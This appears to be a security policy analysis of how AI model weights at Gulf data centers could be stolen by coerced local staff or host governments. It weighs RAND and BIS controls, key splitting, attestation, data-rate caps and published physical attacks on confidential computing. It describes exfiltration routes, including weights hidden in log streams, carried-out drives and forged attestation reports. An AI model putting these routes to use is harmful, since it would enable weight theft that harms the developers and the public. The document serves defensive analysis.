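RAND's measures also take little account of which country an administrator works in, which is reasonable for an American company defending an American building. In the Gulf, one SL5 rule could backfire. RAND recommends minimizing outside connections to the most sensitive network and doing other work in person. This makes hacking harder, but it would put the people with the most access within reach of the local police.

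### Approval, administration and keys abroad

At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. Making a full copy of the weights takes several approvals, including one from a senior executive, and RAND recommends authorizing no more than 20 people to make copies. If both approvers live in Abu Dhabi, an official can threaten them both. At least one approver must therefore be based abroad, and the system must refuse any request that lacks approval from someone abroad.

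Cryptography can prevent site staff from unlocking a model's weights on their own. An operator can split the key into three shares, any two of which unlock the weights, and keep only one share at a site in Abu Dhabi. An official who threatened everyone on the site could then get only one of the two shares needed. This protection fails if two shares are kept there, because staff could unlock the weights without anyone abroad.

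The approver abroad sees only the request, though, and may not know that the administrator who sent it is being coerced. She could ask for access to repair a fault that she caused herself. The approver should check the fault against alarms that the administrator doesn't control, and call a second person on site. RAND's SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that guards the weights take effect, so that others have time to object. These controls are weakest in emergencies. RAND notes that systems with shared approval commonly have a bypass for urgent cases, and a coerced administrator can create an urgent case.

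Moving administration abroad removes most of the passwords that an official could demand from site staff. Engineers in Texas install the software and control the accounts, while technicians in Abu Dhabi replace parts on instruction and have no accounts on the machines. The technicians can still open a server or connect a device to it. Servers also contain a separate controller for managing them from outside the operating system, and the operator has to keep local staff out of that too.

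Keeping the encryption keys abroad protects stored weights. When a machine starts up and passes a check, a server in the United States sends it the key. Anyone who steals the machine's drive gets unreadable data. But the machine has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so withholding the next key has no effect on a machine that is already running.

The operator could require every machine to renew its authorization each hour and shut down if the renewal fails. Someone who seized the building and cut its connections could then run the machines for at most an hour. But any cable break that took longer than an hour to repair would also stop the service. After the drone strikes of March 2026, a company with paying customers in the Gulf would be tempted to extend the interval to a day.

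### Escorts, searches, rotation and logs

Under RAND's strictest rules, nobody touches the system without another trusted person present, and staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drilled holes, swapped cables and hidden devices. Phones, laptops and USB sticks are banned from Security Level 4 (SL4) up. These rules protect well against one person acting alone but poorly against a government, because the same police can pressure the technician, the escort and the guard who searches bags.

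RAND also wants the AI company or a high-end security firm, rather than the building's owner, to handle physical security. A tenant of Khazna would have to negotiate that. Live cameras are a cheaper improvement if the person watching them is abroad and can respond. That person can't stop a technician in Abu Dhabi from opening a cabinet, but can shut down the servers inside it.

American export rules don't add much here. Supplement No. 10, which BIS publishes but doesn't currently enforce in this respect, requires either round-the-clock guard patrols or perimeter sensors with a 15-minute response. Neither would stop a technician who enters with a valid badge.

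Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend mandatory vacations and rotating duties at their fourth level, partly because irregularities tend to surface when the usual operator is away. If the operator also assigns shifts at short notice, an official can't be sure who will be working with whom. Rotation is most useful against thefts that take months and does little to stop one that takes a night. It also gives more people access. If a site rotates 24 technicians through the server hall when six would do, the official has 18 more people to choose from.

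Copies of the logs kept abroad let someone reconstruct what happened, and SL4 calls for one-way hardware links so that nobody can edit the records afterwards. But a log may show only that a server lost power, not who opened it, so the operator should treat a gap in the records as an alarm.

An administrator could also try to smuggle a model off the site by hiding pieces of it in the log stream. If 100,000 chips each send one byte of status information per second, the site exports 100 kilobytes a second. Short log messages in a fixed format leave less room for hidden data.

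### How fast a model can leak

To prevent slow leaks of model weights, paragraph 15 of the BIS supplement requires the company to determine how much data must leave through each interface that could give someone access to a covered model's weights, monitor the outgoing traffic, and cap it at that rate. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, the interface may offer only narrow, well-defined functions, such as answering prompts or fine-tuning, and the company must secure it against model extraction.

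Take a model whose weights fill one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds:

10¹² bytes ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

At 63 kilobytes a second, roughly 20 pages of plain text, a one-terabyte model would leak in six months. An engineer reading error messages needs far less data than that, but a popular chatbot sends far more. If 100,000 people use the model at once and each receives 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, the site sends out 20 megabytes a second, enough to carry a terabyte in 14 hours. A cap on outgoing data can't protect a service like that, so the company has to make sure that the service sends out only answers.

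Even a limit of 63 kilobytes a second is probably too high for the other interfaces, because a thief could shrink the weights by storing each number less precisely, or take only part of the model. RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the weights in memory, which lowers the threshold to about 6 kilobytes a second. The BIS text also applies its limit to each interface separately, so ten interfaces running just under 63 kilobytes a second could together leak the terabyte in about 18 days.

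RAND's suggested SL4 limit caps the combined data leaving a protected area, over all connections, at about 5% of the weights' size per year. For one terabyte of weights, that is 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is 40 times stricter than the BIS threshold and enough for only about eight chatbot users at a time, on the same assumptions as before. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful, while others said that they didn't work and would badly hurt legitimate use. The supporters have the better case for an engineers' maintenance connection, and the critics have the better case for a public service.

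None of these limits applies to a drive that someone carries out of the building. A technician who takes ten minutes to carry out a terabyte moves data at 1.7 gigabytes a second, about 26,000 times the BIS threshold, and the network monitor records nothing. He may not need an excuse, because replacing failed drives is his job. The main protection is encryption with the key held abroad. The operator can also destroy failed drives inside the hall, on camera, instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

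### Confidential computing and people with physical access

Drive encryption doesn't protect a model while it is running. Confidential computing is meant to do that by using hardware to keep data encrypted in memory, so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on recent AI chips. The protection covers the weights, the users' prompts and the answers while they are in the main processor, in the AI chip's memory, and on the links between chips.

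Attestation determines whether a machine receives the key to the model's weights. When the machine starts, its hardware measures the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the chipmaker. A key server in the United States checks the signature and compares the measurement with the version the company approved. It sends the key to the weights only if both checks pass. If an administrator in Abu Dhabi had installed a program that copied the model, the measurement would not match and the weights would stay locked.

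Attestation proves which code a machine loaded, but not that the code is safe, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one of the main designs. RAND therefore wants the protected machine to run only audited code that can output nothing but the model's answers.

The same primer explains a more serious limit for a Gulf site. In an ordinary cloud, one company usually runs the host software and houses the hardware. The design is meant to stop this company from reading its customers' data through software, but it relies on the company not to attack the chips physically. At the Abu Dhabi campus, that means relying on the landlord, G42's Khazna, not to do so.

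In 2025, researchers showed that physical attacks on these systems were practical by attaching equipment to a server's memory and recovering secrets that the encryption should have hidden. Two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek. A third, TEE.fail, worked on the newer type and against the latest protections from Intel and AMD. Its discoverers said it also broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips, which relies on the protected environment in the main processor.

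That last result also undermines the protection gained by holding keys abroad. On Intel's systems, an attacker can extract the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge them (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). The server in the United States could then send the key that decrypts the weights to an unprotected machine.

The chipmakers don't promise to protect against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because such attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on scope. Nvidia's design inherits the assumptions of the processors it works with, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). AMD did release fixes in December 2025 for another flaw that required physical access, even though its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*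 also places that flaw outside the guarantee. But stopping TEE.fail and Battering RAM at the source would require changes to the processor's memory encryption, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for them.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack when the research was published. A cooling mechanic is unlikely to be the first to do so, because the attack needs special equipment and skill and may interrupt the server, which a team abroad could notice. However, a state can supply a specialist and the equipment, and would then need the mechanic only to let the specialist in.

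Sakurai proposes that each organization issue a certificate for every chip it manages, so that an attacker can't pass off a machine in his own workshop as one in a guarded data center. Checking the certificate takes a few milliseconds. The proposal explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, such as a coerced technician. The certificate would still correctly identify a server as the AI company's while a member of staff was opening it.

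The scheme would still be useful in the Gulf in one way, because it lets the organization cancel a machine's certificate without waiting for the chipmaker. A team in Seattle could cancel the certificate whenever a server loses power unexpectedly or someone opens its case, and withhold the server's keys until the team knows why.

Some attacks don't require physical access to a server. Tom's Hardware describes an attack on AMD's system in which whoever controls a server's startup software could read protected memory and forge attestation reports. Cloud providers control that software, and AMD's design is supposed to protect customers even from them. A government could exploit such a flaw without threatening a technician, by ordering the company that owns the servers to change their startup software.

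Confidential computing is still worth having because an attacker then has to tamper with the hardware or find a flaw like the one in AMD's system to copy the weights. Without it, a coerced administrator may be able to copy them from her desk.

### What an engineer can give away by talking

Encryption doesn't protect what people know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues study algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. A company can keep model weights, which are large files, on a few servers, but an insight may be only a few lines of code and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The researchers consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights, including extortion and questions that sound like ordinary professional curiosity. Their workshop participants considered attacks through people the highest priority.

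A state that owns chips could gain more from stealing a better training method than from stealing a model's weights, because the method would improve every model it builds afterwards, while the weights would let it run one system. Using the method requires computing power, data and skilled engineers, and the UAE and Saudi Arabia are buying computing power on a very large scale.

The report's main remedy is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. At a Gulf site, this means giving technicians repair instructions without the reasons behind the design, and delivering software in a form they can run but not easily read. The BIS supplement bans windows in the server core, but a technician's repair screen can show as much as a window would.

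Visitors may be a bigger problem than the permanent staff. If a cluster malfunctions, the company will want to send the engineer who designed its software. She will know years of research, and revoking her site access can't remove that knowledge. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict international travel policies among the measures they add at their fourth level. A video call is safer than sending her, even if the repair takes a week longer.

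### Use, fine-tuning and training

How much local staff could reach depends largely on how the company uses the machines. They could reach the most when it is training a new model and the least when it is running a finished one for users.

| Work at the site | What has to be there | What a coerced worker might reach | Supplement No. 10, for the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a finished model | Final weights, prompts and answers, software for serving users | Hardware that holds the weights; perhaps users' data | Allowed |
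| Fine-tuning | The same, plus new training examples and altered versions of the model | More copies, and a more flexible interface | Allowed up to 25% of the original training computation |
| Full training | Training data and code, and saved versions of the unfinished model | Weights, methods and the results of experiments | Needs permission from BIS in the Gulf |

The machines only have to accept and return text to serve users, so nobody on site needs to open the weights. The company can also choose which model to send. Keeping its newest model in Texas and running last year's in Abu Dhabi would limit the loss from a theft, though it wouldn't make theft any harder.

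Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model with further training, requires broader access. RAND describes a restricted version in which researchers send in data and corrections without reading the weights directly. But the BIS allowance is large. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, a quarter is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which can be a major project with its own engineers and failures to investigate.

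Full training is much harder to close off. Researchers stop runs, inspect them and change the code, and many of the usual debugging tools give full access to the weights. The system also saves copies of the unfinished model at intervals, and RAND lists forgotten copies like these among the ways weights leak. The researchers could do most of this work from California, but local staff would still work near the machines that hold the training code and the saved copies. A company that worries about coercion has good reason to train at home and use its Gulf sites to serve customers.

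### Pressure on several people, or an order to the employer

Most security rules depend on the second person being honest, but a host state can detain a whole shift or give an order to the company that employs it. The table assumes an American AI company rents the machines from a local landlord and holds the keys itself.

| Measure | If officials press several local workers at once | If the state orders the landlord to help |
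|---|---|---|
| Two approvers, both local | Fails | Fails if they work for the landlord |
| One approver abroad | Holds | Holds |
| Administration from abroad | Holds for accounts, not for hardware | The landlord can cut the connection or admit someone |
| Keys abroad | Hold for stored weights | Hold for stored weights |
| Escorts and searches | Fail | Fail |
| Staff rotation | Helps little | Fails |
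| Logs copied abroad | Still give a warning, except about some physical acts | The landlord can cut the link, which is itself a warning |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hold only if local staff can't change them | The landlord may be able to route around them |
| Confidential computing | Weak once a specialist can reach the hardware | Weak, for the same reason |

Every entry in the second column changes if the employer holds the keys. If Humain runs its own model in Riyadh, the Saudi government doesn't need to pressure anyone, because it owns the company. An American customer of Humain is safer only if it keeps its own keys and approvers, and even then Humain's staff control the building.

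An order could also go to the American company's local subsidiary. A manager there can truthfully reply that nobody in the country is able to comply, which puts her in a much better position than if she could comply but refused. But this protects her only if the officials believe her. An interrogator who has never heard of the arrangement may assume she is hiding a password and keep questioning her. To reduce that risk, the company could explain the arrangement to the government before the site opens and also describe it publicly in detail.

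The state can then pressure the approver abroad. If officials detain the Abu Dhabi manager and hint that she could go home once headquarters approves a "routine" transfer, a colleague in Texas must choose between approving it and risking her continued detention. No single approver should have to make that decision. The company could freeze all approvals for a site as soon as anyone who works there is detained, and pass the demand to its executives and the State Department. This might prolong the manager's detention, and the company should tell her so before she takes the job.
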